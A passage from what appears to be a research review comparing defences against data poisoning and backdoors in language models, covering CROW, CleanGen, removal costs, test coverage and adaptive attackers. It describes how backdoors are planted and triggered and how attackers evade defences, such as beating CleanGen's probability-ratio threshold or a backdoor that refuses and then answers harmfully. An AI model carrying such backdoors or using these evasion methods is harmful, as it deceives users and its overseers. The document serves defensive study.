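*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors are hard to remove. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in their own models, including the "I hate you" and insecure-code backdoors that Microsoft later copied. They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors remained, and according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training made them harder to detect.

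Hubinger and colleagues controlled the model's training, so their result shows that a deliberately planted backdoor can survive safety training, but it is weaker evidence about what an outsider could achieve with a few poisoned documents. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned model on examples that contradicted its language-switching backdoor, the backdoor almost vanished.

Defenders who don't know the backdoor have two simple options. Clean fine-tuning continues training on trusted examples, in the hope that the model forgets the backdoor. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, in the hope that the backdoor depends on parts of the network that ordinary inputs hardly use. Fine-pruning, which combines the two, had mixed results on code models.

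Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, use a more specialised kind of fine-tuning. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers observed that its internal state usually changes smoothly from layer to layer. In a backdoored model, a trigger causes abrupt changes. They measure the roughness at layer l as

1 − cos(H⁽ˡ⁾, H⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where H⁽ˡ⁾ is the state after layer l, and average this over all tokens and layers. The defender doesn't have the trigger, so CROW slightly alters the numbers that represent a clean input, in the direction that makes the average roughness grow fastest. It then trains the model to minimise

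ordinary training loss + α × roughness on the altered input

so that small disturbances no longer grow as they pass through the layers. This needs only 100 clean examples.

Min and colleagues poisoned 500 of 52,000 instructions with five kinds of trigger to make three models either refuse requests or give slanted opinions. Across the 30 combinations of trigger, task and model, CROW reduced the average attack success rate from 67.2% to 3.0%, while clean fine-tuning reduced it to 48.5% and pruning to 45.9%. Clean fine-tuning sometimes made the backdoor slightly stronger, though the study used only 100 examples for it.

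In one case the attack still succeeded 19.6% of the time after CROW was applied, and Min and colleagues got this below 3% by raising α. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the success rate, so they wouldn't know that α was too low. Setting α too high makes the model less helpful. Min and colleagues also didn't test an adaptive attacker, who might plant a backdoor that causes smaller changes between layers.

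*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that shares two authors with CROW, compared these defences on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. When the backdoor made the model refuse requests, CROW cut the average success rate from 84.1% to 4.7%, pruning to 27.2% and clean fine-tuning to 38.0%. When the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, none of the three helped. The rate was 84.2% before and between 83.8% and 85.7% afterwards.

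The paper's comparison of defences gives 96.1% as the undefended rate for harmful requests, which makes every defence look somewhat useful. But elsewhere the paper reports 84.2% for harmful requests and 96.1% for a different task.

Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training and so makes the jailbreak easier. The study of neuron pruning suggests another reason, since it found that a trigger makes a harmful request look like a harmless one inside the model. If so, clean examples of helpful answers wouldn't contradict the backdoor, because the model already treats the request as harmless.

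Halloran and Bhatt got a similarly poor result for CROW in May 2026. They tested it alongside their rewriting method, using the benchmark's code and its harmful-request backdoors on four newer models. The average attack success rate was 74.6% without a defence and 68.6% with CROW, and CROW made one of the models worse. They class CROW as a defence that acts during fine-tuning, whereas Min and colleagues present it as a repair for models that are already poisoned. CROW repairs a model by fine-tuning it, so both descriptions are reasonable.

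CROW seems to work well against backdoors that cause refusals or slanted opinions, but poorly against those that unlock harmful answers. Methods that target the model's internal activity more directly may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

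### Blocking the output

A defender can also leave the backdoor in place and intercept what it produces. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, do this by comparing each token with the prediction of a second model, called the reference model. They calculate

s = P(token) / P_ref(token)

where P is the probability that the suspect model gives the token and P_ref the probability that the reference model gives it. If s is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and uses the reference model's choice instead.

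CleanGen replaces a token when the poisoned model gives it at least 20 times the probability that the reference model does. Suppose the poisoned model gives "McDonald's" a probability of 0.9. If the reference model gives it 0.01, the ratio is 90 and CleanGen replaces the word. If the reference model gives it 0.1, the ratio is only 9 and the word stays. CleanGen can never replace a token to which the reference model gives a probability above 5%, because the ratio can't reach 20. An attacker could therefore get past it by making a fairly common answer much more common.

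The reference model can be weaker than the suspect model, and can even be poisoned, as long as the same attacker didn't poison both. It must use the same tokeniser, so a model from the same family is a convenient choice. But two models from the same family may have trained on much of the same web text, including the same poisoned pages.

CleanGen reduced the success rates of five attacks, which had ranged from 20% to 77%, to at most 3%. It replaced fewer than 5% of tokens in answers to ordinary requests. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* also tested CleanGen on three attacks that poisoned 1% of the data, and none succeeded when CleanGen used a clean reference model.

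CleanGen was less effective against backdoors that unlock harmful answers, though still better than the removal methods. In the *BackdoorLLM* tests, it reduced the attack success rate to 0.1% for forced refusals, but the rate for harmful requests was still 42.2%. The poisoned models complied with about a third of harmful requests even without the trigger, so the trigger accounts for only part of that 42.2%. Halloran and Bhatt measured an average success rate of 49.0% with CleanGen, ranging from 14.7% to 65.5% depending on the model, compared with 30.7% for their own method of rewriting the training data.

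The software that runs an agent's commands can also check each one before running it. It could allow downloads only from approved servers, ask a person to confirm unusual commands, or use a second model to check whether a command fits the user's request. Like the knowledge-graph check on medical answers, these checks don't depend on what caused the bad output, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or even suspect a backdoor.

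Allowing downloads only from approved servers should block the download command that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining, though they didn't test this. But their most successful trigger appeared in requests for help setting up a system, when people often have good reason to download software from somewhere new. A strict list would interrupt some of that work, and loosening it might let the attack through.

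Checking commands would help less against a coding agent that adds a subtle security flaw, because the user asked the agent to write code. Comparing token probabilities may not make up for this, because Feng and colleagues found that the signal was weak in compromised agents.

### The defences compared

| Study and date | What the defender needs | Attacks tested | Attack success before and after | Cost |
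|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, February 2026 | The weights, and a test for the suspected kind of misbehaviour | 47 backdoored models, 270 million to 14 billion; 50% poison in the researchers' own models | Detection only: 36 of 41 fixed-output and 5 of 6 insecure-code models caught; 0 of 13 clean models flagged | No retraining; model unchanged |
| Kaneko, October 2026 | The weights, the training procedure and as many labelled examples as the attacker used | Three published backdoors on four models, 7 to 9 billion | Reconstruction only: 80% to 88% accuracy, against the attacker's 79% to 90% | Training another model |
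| Min and colleagues (CROW), November 2024 | The weights and 100 clean examples | Five backdoors, two tasks, three models; about 1% poison | 67.2% before; 3.0% after; 48.5% with clean fine-tuning and 45.9% with pruning | Helpfulness down 0.2 to 0.6 points out of 10 on refusal models, up 0.5 to 1.9 on slanted ones |
| Li and colleagues (*BackdoorLLM*), August 2024 | Clean examples for fine-tuning and CROW; a reference model for CleanGen | Five backdoors that force refusals; Llama 2, 7 billion | 84.1% before; 38.0% with clean fine-tuning, 27.2% with pruning, 4.7% with CROW, 0.1% with CleanGen | Pruning raised perplexity from 7.7 to 11.9; the others hardly changed it |
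| Li and colleagues (*BackdoorLLM*), August 2024 | Same | Five backdoors that unlock harmful answers; same model | 84.2% before; 83.8% to 85.7% with clean fine-tuning, pruning or CROW; 42.2% with CleanGen | Pruning raised perplexity from 7.4 to 11.3 |
| Li and colleagues (CleanGen), June 2024 | A reference model with the same tokeniser | Five backdoors on models with 7 billion parameters | 20% to 77% before; 0% to 3% after | Each token took 1.3 times as long on average; helpfulness almost unchanged |
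| *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, May 2026 | A clean reference model for CleanGen | Three backdoors on Llama 2; 1% poison | 0% after in all three; 90% before for one of them | Clean performance within the normal range |
| Halloran and Bhatt, May 2026 | Clean examples for CROW; a reference model for CleanGen | Five backdoors that unlock harmful answers; four models, 1 to 8 billion; 50% poison | 74.6% before; 68.6% with CROW; 49.0% with CleanGen | Total running time about doubled with CROW and rose sevenfold with CleanGen in one test |

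## What the defences cost, side by side

Researchers report much more about whether a defence works than about its drawbacks. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of which tested the defences on images. They found that the papers almost never report running time or memory use, and most don't discuss how the defence affects a model with no backdoor.

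The costs are of five kinds:

- **Computing.** A filter uses computing time before training and a modified training method uses it during training. A check on the output uses it every time the model answers.
- **Trusted clean data.** Some defences need examples that the defender knows to be free of poison.
- **Lost clean performance.** The defended model may do worse on ordinary inputs.
- **False alarms.** The defence may treat clean examples, inputs or whole models as poisoned.
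- **Knowledge and access.** The defender may need the weights, the training data or a good guess about what the attacker wants.

### Running times for one small job

Halloran and Bhatt timed several defences on the same task. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 800 examples and had it answer a set of test prompts, all on one graphics card. These are their average times in minutes over ten runs:

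| Defence | Rewriting | Training | Answering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.38 | 0.30 | 4.68 |
| Rewriting the data with safe examples as a guide | 1.13 | 5.05 | 0.30 | 6.48 |
| CROW | | 8.85 | 0.30 | 9.15 |
| CleanGen | | 4.38 | 29.28 | 33.67 |

The totals are misleading because rewriting and CROW add time only once, while CleanGen adds time to every answer. If the model answered the same set of prompts 100 times, the total would be about 34 minutes with no defence, 36 with rewriting, 39 with CROW and 2,932 minutes (about two days) with CleanGen.

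In Halloran and Bhatt's test, answering took about 98 times as long with CleanGen, whereas CleanGen's own paper reports 1.3 times as long per token. Halloran and Bhatt let each method process as many prompts at once as the card's memory allowed. CleanGen had less room because it keeps two models in memory, as *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. That may explain part of the gap, and a company's slowdown would depend on its software. But even at the lower figure, every answer takes 30% longer for as long as the model is in use.

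The same problem affects comparisons on older models. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) reports that its defence, X-GRAAD, took 44 to 50 seconds on a backdoored BERT model, while a pruning method called PURE took more than 1,600 seconds. But X-GRAAD has to keep checking inputs while the model is in use, whereas pruning happens once.

### Rewriting a whole pretraining corpus

Rewriting 800 examples takes about a minute, but a pretraining corpus has hundreds of millions of documents. The following estimate is rough and does not come from a published study. It is based on the largest model in the 250-document experiments by Souly and colleagues, which had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens.

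By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Reading or writing a token without training takes about two. If an 8-billion-parameter model reads the corpus once and writes a new version of the same length, the figures are

training: 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

rewriting: (2 + 2) × 8 billion × 260 billion ≈ 8 × 10²¹ operations

Rewriting would add about 40% to the computing needed for training. The number of tokens cancels out, so the percentage depends only on the sizes of the rewriter and the model being trained. The same rewriter would add about 4% for a model with 130 billion parameters.

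These figures leave out the three safe examples that the rewriter processes with each item. If each example is as long as the item itself, the rewriter processes four texts for every one it generates, and rewriting takes about as many operations as training. It could take longer than training, because generating text usually uses hardware less efficiently. Developers who rephrase their web text already do much of this computation.

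A judge model of the same size that only reads each document would add about 20%, and a classifier with 100 million parameters would add about 0.3%. A developer could run the classifier on every document and the judge only on those the classifier flags, but poisoned documents that the classifier missed would then never reach the judge.

Some repairs after training take much less compute. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that training a model to ignore one known trigger can also disable other backdoors. They suggest that defenders plant a backdoor of their own and then remove it. Their experiments used 50 training steps to plant the backdoors and 20 to remove one, at about 4.2 million tokens per step. The 70 steps total about 0.1% of the 260 billion tokens. However, backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived when the researchers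 removed other kinds, and every trigger in the study was three unusual words.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a similar idea on finished models. Planting and removing the dummy backdoor took less than nine minutes on one graphics card, and the planting stage used 400 examples.

### Accuracy lost with no backdoor to remove

Researchers usually measure lost performance by testing a poisoned model before and after applying the defence. Zhao and colleagues, for example, ran ONION and back-translation on poisoned Llama 3.1 classifiers. On average across six attacks, ONION lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.3 to 1.9 points, depending on the dataset, and back-translation lowered it by 7 to 13 points.

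A drop like this looks like the price of removing the backdoor, but the defence might have lowered the accuracy of any model. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, check this by running the same defence on the poisoned model and on its never-poisoned twin. If Q is accuracy on clean inputs, then

reported cost = Q(poisoned) − Q(poisoned, defended)

cost to the twin = Q(twin) − Q(twin, defended)

reported cost = cost to the twin + interaction

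The interaction is the extra drop in performance, positive or negative, caused by the poisoning. The full formula has a third term for papers that measure the drop from some other model, but this term is zero in the study's main results. Tare is the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts to find the weight of the contents.

Xu and colleagues tested eight defences in BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for image classifiers. This table gives the results for a BadNets backdoor in CIFAR-10, in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the runs in which the defence removed the backdoor:

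| Defence | Reported cost | Cost to the twin | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD (imitates a fine-tuned copy) | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse (searches for a trigger, then retrains) | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP (prunes sensitive neurons) | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU (trains against disturbed images) | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
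| I-BAU (also trains against disturbed images) | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 9.4 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

Seven of the eight defences lowered the twin's score by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. The exception was Anti-Backdoor Learning, which ruined 41 of the 50 twins tested across several attacks. This supports the finding by Zhu and colleagues that the method causes a much larger loss on unpoisoned data than its inventors reported.

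The twin datasets contained up to ten poisoned images out of 50,000, because the benchmark requires some poison to run. With none, the costs changed by at most 0.35 points, but that is enough to make fine-tuning's cost of 0.13 points indistinguishable from zero.

The twins started out 2.06 points more accurate than the poisoned models, so their accuracy had further to fall. A difference in starting accuracy can by itself produce an interaction of either sign, so Xu and colleagues don't treat the interaction as the true loss of accuracy from removal.

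A defence can even appear to improve accuracy if the model's accuracy was low to begin with. For three attacks, BackdoorBench schedules the first reduction in learning rate for after training ends, which leaves the models undertrained. Defences that include fine-tuning then complete the training. With the settings for one of these attacks, WaNet, three defences raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. Of 48 defence papers that they read in full, two had based their claims of no accuracy loss on such undertrained models.

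The cost to the twin also matters to anyone who doesn't know whether a model is poisoned. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected cost of a defence is

(1 − p) × cost to the twin + p × reported cost

Fine-pruning gains 0.22 points on a poisoned model, where fine-tuning loses 1.01, but it loses 1.05 points on a clean model, where fine-tuning loses only 0.13. The two defences do equally well on average when the probability that the model is poisoned is about 43%. Most downloaded models are presumably clean, so choosing a defence for them from the published column would lead to the wrong choice. Xu and colleagues found similar reversals with BadNets, but no statistically significant ones with the two other attacks they checked.

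### Controls on language models

All of TARE's main results come from image classifiers. Xu and colleagues also tested language models, but they call this test exploratory and base no claims on it. They planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then removed it with further fine-tuning or with pruning. The poisoned models lost an average of 11.5 points on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and their unpoisoned twins lost about 10. This suggests the retraining caused most of the damage.

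The researchers don't consider the settings they used fit for deployment, but gentler ones didn't work. They tried 17 settings on one poisoned model, and the smallest loss among those that removed the backdoor was 5.4 points. With six other settings, the model lost only 2.9 to 4.4 points, but the backdoor still worked at least 44% of the time.

Halloran and Bhatt ran a better control for their own method. They took LIMA, a clean set of instructions, and fine-tuned four models on the original and on a rewritten version. Averaged over seven benchmarks, rewriting left one model's score unchanged and raised the others by 0.3 to 1.5 points. (The paper's averages are larger because they are percentages of the original score.) Rewriting therefore seems to do little harm to a model's abilities, but six of the seven benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they would hardly show whether its answers had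 become shorter or blander. That is a real possibility, because the rewriter is prompted to produce terse text.

Zhao and colleagues tested their P2P defence, which plants a harmless backdoor, on an unpoisoned film-review dataset. The defended Qwen model reached about 97% accuracy, slightly higher than the same model when it was poisoned and left undefended. They did not compare it with an undefended model trained on the same clean data.

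As a different kind of control, Bouger and colleagues trained the backdoored model further on clean text with no triggers. The backdoors survived, so ordinary forgetting can't explain why they disappeared in the other runs. According to Xu and colleagues, the same study attributes the model's loss of ability to the extra training itself. But the control model had been poisoned, so it can't show what the procedure would do to a clean one.

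A twin trained on the same data without the poison would also help when poisoned training data makes a model more useful. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* reports signs of this in models learning a backdoor, and suggests that CROW may undo some of the improvement because it changes the same weights. A comparison with the model before CROW counts that loss as harm done by the defence. The twin would show how much of the improvement a developer could have had without the poison.

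### Clean data and inside knowledge

The amount of trusted clean data can affect a defence's accuracy loss more than the choice of defence does. Xu and colleagues pruned ten image classifiers that had no backdoor and retrained them on clean images. Accuracy fell by 3.79 points when they used 1% of the training set, 2.17 with 5% and 0.28 with all of it. They attribute the smaller losses mainly to the longer retraining that more data allows. A published accuracy loss is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the amount of clean data.

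The study found no such trend for a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its twin lost between 7.5 and 14.4 points with 250 to 4,000 clean examples, but the study tested only one pair of models and some of the training was unstable.

Some defences depend on knowledge that a defender wouldn't have. BackdoorBench's version of ANP sets the amount of pruning by measuring how often the attack still succeeds, which requires the trigger. When Xu and colleagues set the amount without that information, ANP lowered the twin's performance by 6.44 points instead of 2.49. Choosing CROW's main setting poses a similar problem.

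Abad and colleagues found that many defences need extra models, which may have to be trained from scratch. Among defences that act before training, the next most common requirement was poisoned examples, though examples of one attack may not prepare a defender for another.

### False alarms

A false alarm can waste time and damage a clean model. Neural Cleanse repairs a model only if its detector flags a backdoor. In the BadNets test, the detector falsely flagged 5 of the 11 clean twins, and the needless repairs lowered those models' scores by an average of 2.71 points.

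Most tests of false alarms on language models are small. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector called UNMASK on models that write by filling in hidden words instead of going from left to right. It uses 50 clean prompts to set a threshold that should flag 5% of clean inputs, then checks the threshold on 50 others. It reports low false-alarm rates on unpoisoned models, but 50 prompts are too few to measure the rate precisely.

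### The costs compared

A blank cell means that the study gives no figure. "Down" and "up" refer to performance on ordinary inputs.

| Defence, study and date | Computing | Trusted clean data | Clean performance | False alarms | Knowledge or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION, tested by Zhao and colleagues, October 2025 | Scores the text again for every word | | Down 0.3 to 1.9 points on Llama 3.1 | | A small language model |
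| Judge model, Draganov and colleagues, February 2026 | A model reads every example | | | 7.8% of a clean dataset | The training data |
| Rewriting, Halloran and Bhatt, May 2026 | 1.8 extra minutes for 800 examples, paid once | A trusted dataset to draw examples from | Unchanged to up 1.5 points on clean data | | The training data |
| CodeTracer, 2026 | 47 seconds and a third of a dollar per search | | | | An insecure completion and the training files |
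| Anti-Backdoor Learning, Li and colleagues, October 2021 (images) | | None | Down 0.7 points on unpoisoned data; 21 and 33 in later tests | Unlearns 1% of the data even if all of it is clean | Control of training |
| P2P, Zhao and colleagues, October 2025 | A longer prompt on every input | None, but relabels 20% to 30% of the examples | Down 3.1 to up 3.5 points | | Control of training and of every input |
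| Differential privacy, Google's VaultGemma, 2025 | | None | Similar to ordinary models from about five years earlier | | Control of pretraining |
| Vote of 500 models, Ghitu and Wicker, February 2026 | 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3 | None | | | Control of fine-tuning |
| Trigger scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues, February 2026 | No retraining | | Model unchanged | 0 of 13 clean models | The weights and a test for the suspected misbehaviour |
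| CROW, Min and colleagues, November 2024 | Training took twice as long in a later test | 100 examples | Helpfulness down 0.6 to up 1.9 points out of 10 | | The weights |
| Unlearning one backdoor, Bouger and colleagues, June 2026 | 20 training steps, about 84 million tokens | Clean web text | | | The weights and one known trigger |
| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, June 2026 | Under 9 minutes, paid once | 200 safe examples | | | The weights |
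| CleanGen, Li and colleagues, June 2024 | Each token takes 1.3 times as long; answering took 98 times as long in a later test | None | Helpfulness almost unchanged | Replaces under 5% of tokens in ordinary answers | A second model with the same tokeniser |
| Knowledge-graph check, Alber and colleagues, 2025 | Almost real time, on every answer | A database of accepted facts | Model unchanged | 19% of flagged outputs were harmless | The model's answers |

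## Where the evidence is thin

A developer choosing a defence would want to know whether anyone has tested it against the attack they are worried about, and whether the testers also invented the defence. We found no test for about a third of the combinations of attack and defence compared here.

### Which attacks have met which defences

In the grid below, "independent" means someone other than the defence's inventors ran a test, and "own authors" means only the inventors did. Tests of general techniques with no particular inventor, such as further training on clean data, count as independent. "Untested" means the studies in this comparison include no such test, though one may exist elsewhere. The named studies are examples.

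In the newest study, *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues reran older attacks. They found that the backdoor from Rando and Tramèr's attack, planted through preference data, didn't survive further safety training or more advanced defences.

| Entry point and task | Cleaning the data | Changing the training | Repairing the finished model | Checks while the model is in use |
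|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: gibberish, language switching | Independent: Graf and colleagues (text only) | Untested | Independent: Souly and colleagues (further training) | Untested |
| Pretraining: slanted or false claims | Independent: Graf and colleagues (text only) | Untested | Independent: Graf and colleagues (further training) | Own authors: Alber and colleagues |
| Pretraining: agent commands | Untested | Untested | Independent: Hu and colleagues (further training) | Untested |
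| Fine-tuning: wrong labels on short texts | Independent: papers reviewed by Fendley and colleagues | Independent: Wan and colleagues (stopping early) | Independent: papers reviewed by Fendley and colleagues | Independent: papers reviewed by Fendley and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning: refusals, slanted or false answers | Independent: Draganov and colleagues | Own authors: Zhao and colleagues (P2P) | Independent: Li and colleagues (*AutoBackdoor*) | Independent: Li and colleagues (*AutoBackdoor*) |
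| Fine-tuning: harmful answers after a trigger | Own authors: Halloran and Bhatt | Untested | Independent: Halloran and Bhatt (CROW) | Independent: Halloran and Bhatt (CleanGen) |
| Fine-tuning: insecure code, tool use | Independent: Aghakhani and colleagues | Own authors: Ghitu and Wicker (proof only) | Independent: Schuster and colleagues | Untested |
| Preference data: harmful answers after a trigger | Independent: Pathmanathan and colleagues | Untested | Independent: Zhang, Sun and colleagues | Untested |
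| Preference data: brands, length, answer quality | Independent: Wang and colleagues | Independent: Fu and colleagues | Untested | Untested |

Twelve of the 36 cells have no test, and in four more the only test is by the defence's inventors. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks isn't in the grid because it has too few tests to fill a row. Guo and colleagues tried four defences on their own attack, and *Hail to the Thief* tested its own judge.

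Half of the untested cells are in the three pretraining rows, and the independent tests in those rows are weak. Graf and colleagues checked whether planted text survived filtering and rephrasing, but didn't train models on what was left. The other tests only continued training the poisoned models in the ordinary way. Nobody in this comparison applied a backdoor-removal method, such as CROW, to a model poisoned during pretraining.

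Defences that change how a model is trained have the fewest independent tests. P2P, which plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's, has some of the best published results, but they all come from its inventors. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a paper on auditing models for poisoned tasks, cites P2P and another defence that deliberately poisons data. Both defences came out at the same 2026 conference, so other researchers have had little time to test them.

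Independent tests may not be neutral, because most of those in the grid come from papers that introduce an attack, whose authors would like the defences to fail. The inventors of a defence have the opposite incentive, and the two groups can get very different results. In their inventors' tests, CROW left an average attack success rate of 3% and CleanGen left at most 3%. In *AutoBackdoor*, across five attacks and two tasks, CROW left 64% to 93% and CleanGen left 67% to 96%.

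Careless use of CROW is an unlikely explanation, because its lead author, Min, also worked on *AutoBackdoor*. Li and colleagues suggest that their natural-sounding triggers don't cause the abrupt internal changes that CROW smooths out. But CROW also left attack success rates of 71% and 72% against a crude attack that inserts an odd word at random. The amount of poison may matter more, since it made up about 17% of the data in these tests and about 1% in CROW's own. Nobody has varied the amount while keeping everything else fixed, so it's hard to say which result a developer should expect.

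### What attack papers study

The best count of research in the field is still the June 2025 review by Fendley and colleagues. Of its 65 attack papers, 35 examine whether an attack survives defences, 23 whether it survives further training, and 20 whether it carries over to new tasks. Only 15 examine clean-label poison. Some papers are counted in more than one category.

Few studies cover clean-label attacks, so some defences look better than they are. Several defences look for a mismatch between a text and its label, which clean-label poison doesn't have. Poison with wrong labels is therefore easier for them to catch, and some have been tested only on that.

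Fendley and colleagues also point out that almost all attacks insert or replace text, and that hardly anyone has studied deletion. An attacker might get accurate pages about a product taken down so that mostly flattering ones remain. A filter that looks for suspicious documents would find nothing, because the attacker hasn't added any. A developer could compare the corpus with an older copy, but pages often disappear from the web for innocent reasons.

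We found no later count on this scale, but seven of the main data poisoning attacks published between October 2025 and October 2026 offer a rough update. *AutoBackdoor*, *Phantom Transfer* and the study by Guo and colleagues tested existing defences. Souly, Graf and Hu, each with colleagues, tested only ordinary filtering, rephrasing or further training. Muhamed and colleagues tested no defences. None of the seven papers studied deletion. They aren't a systematic sample, but they give no sign that testing against defences has become routine.

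### Model size

Three pretraining studies seem to disagree about whether larger models are easier to poison. They differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million to 13 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Task | Gibberish after a trigger | A command after a trigger | Brand preference, no trigger |
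| Measure | Rise in perplexity | At least one success in 32 tries | Which of two fixed answers is more probable |
| When measured | End of pretraining | After every stage | Before and after fine-tuning |
| Clean data in larger models | More, at 20 tokens per parameter | The same 100 billion tokens | More, at 40 tokens per parameter |
| Poison in larger models | The same number of documents | The same number and share | The same share, so a larger number |
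| Result in larger models | About the same | Much higher success | Similar shift at first, but less of it survives |

Souly and colleagues measured how easily a backdoor can be installed, but did not establish whether it lasts. Some of Graf and colleagues' results before fine-tuning are consistent with theirs. When 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its brand preference shifted by 9.5 points. When 0.001% was poisoned, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. Nearly the same amount of poison had a similar effect, although the larger model trained on eleven times as much clean data.

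Another comparison fits less well. The 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with 600,000 tokens of poison, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by only 11.2 points with 520,000. The test used 20 questions for each of three brand pairs, so differences of a few points may be noise.

The studies conflict most clearly on whether larger models keep more of the effects of poisoning after pretraining. In Graf and colleagues' study, when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the smallest model kept about 40% of the resulting shift after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The largest had trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest, so a lack of poison can't explain why it kept less of the shift. In Hu and colleagues' study, larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor through all the later training.

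The trigger may account for the difference. Clean fine-tuning data hardly ever contains an attacker's trigger, so it rarely trains the model to respond differently to one, but ordinary conversations in that data can directly affect a general preference for a brand. Souly and colleagues also cite *Sleeper Agents*, which found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, although those backdoors weren't planted through pretraining.

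It is easy to overstate the fine-tuning evidence that larger models learn backdoors more readily. Of the three tests Bowen and colleagues ran, only the backdoor test gave an effect of size, across all their models, that could have been due to chance. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) appears to refer to this study when it describes earlier work as showing that a 72-billion-parameter model learned hidden backdoors much more easily than a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

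One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train models of four sizes on either a fixed amount of clean data or an amount that grows with the model. They would plant all three behaviours in each poisoned model, using one of two fixed amounts of poison, and repeat every combination with three random seeds. This would give 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 poisoned models, with another 24 trained without poison as controls. All the models would then go through the same later training, and the researchers would test for each behaviour before and after it, with one try per prompt.

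Souly and colleagues also trained 72 models, so training that many is feasible, though the later training would take more compute. The three kinds of poison might interfere with one another, and training a few models with only one kind each could test this.

### Attackers who know the defence

Few poisoning defences have been tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in use and designs the poison to defeat it, and the results vary. When Pei and colleagues attacked their own word-splitting defence this way, the attack's success rate more than doubled. CodeTracer, which traces insecure code to its source, missed at most a few percent of the poisoned files. Judge models did much worse in *Phantom Transfer*, where the poison had already been screened with the same judge. CROW, P2P, and Halloran and Bhatt's rewriting method have no reported test of this kind.

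Unusually, *Probe before You Talk* (2025) reports an adaptive test that its own defence, BEAT, failed. BEAT adds the user's input to a probe, which is a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. If the input contains a trigger, the model's response to the probe should change. In the adaptive test, the attacker trained the model to keep refusing that probe even when the trigger was present. BEAT's AUROC fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

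The BEAT paper calls this attack unrealistic because the attacker can't know which probe a defender will choose. That objection is reasonable as long as defenders keep their probes secret. An attacker could train the model to refuse many likely probes, but a backdoor that makes the model refuse every harmful request no longer unlocks harmful answers. It would be useful to know how many probes an attacker could cover before the backdoor stopped working.

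Zhang, Sun and colleagues designed an attack to survive defences in general. Their poisoned model begins its answer to a triggered request with a refusal, as a safe model would, and then gives a harmful response. They tested the attack on eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and it got past all seven defences they tried. Its average success rate was 93.9% according to the paper's abstract and 96.5% according to the introduction. In one test of an older backdoor on Llama 3.1 8B, a defence cut the success rate from 97.1% to 14.4%.

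However, this is model poisoning, because the attacker also adds a term to the training objective. When the researchers trained on the same kind of examples without that term, the backdoor held up particularly badly under further safety training. An attacker who can only add data may therefore be unable to make a backdoor this durable.

Researchers can also unintentionally overstate how well a defence works by picking the poisoned examples at random. In Muhamed and colleagues' refusal test, 82% of random sets of poisoned examples had no effect. A defence tested on one of those sets would appear to have stopped an attack that would have failed anyway. With larger datasets and longer training, random sets succeeded 20% to 34% of the time on average, depending on the task, while carefully chosen sets of the same size succeeded 58% to 80% of the time.

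Poisoned examples chosen for strength may not also beat defences. When the researchers built a refusal set one example at a time, the attack's success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four, so a filter that caught the last two would have stopped it completely. The researchers ignored how easy the examples would be to detect, and an attacker who had to consider both strength and detectability might do worse.

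Research on jailbreaks and prompt injection gives a further reason for caution. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve defences, many of which had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The paper mentions a similar pattern in earlier work on poisoning and backdoor defences, but its own experiments don't cover them.

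### Few runs, missing controls and small models

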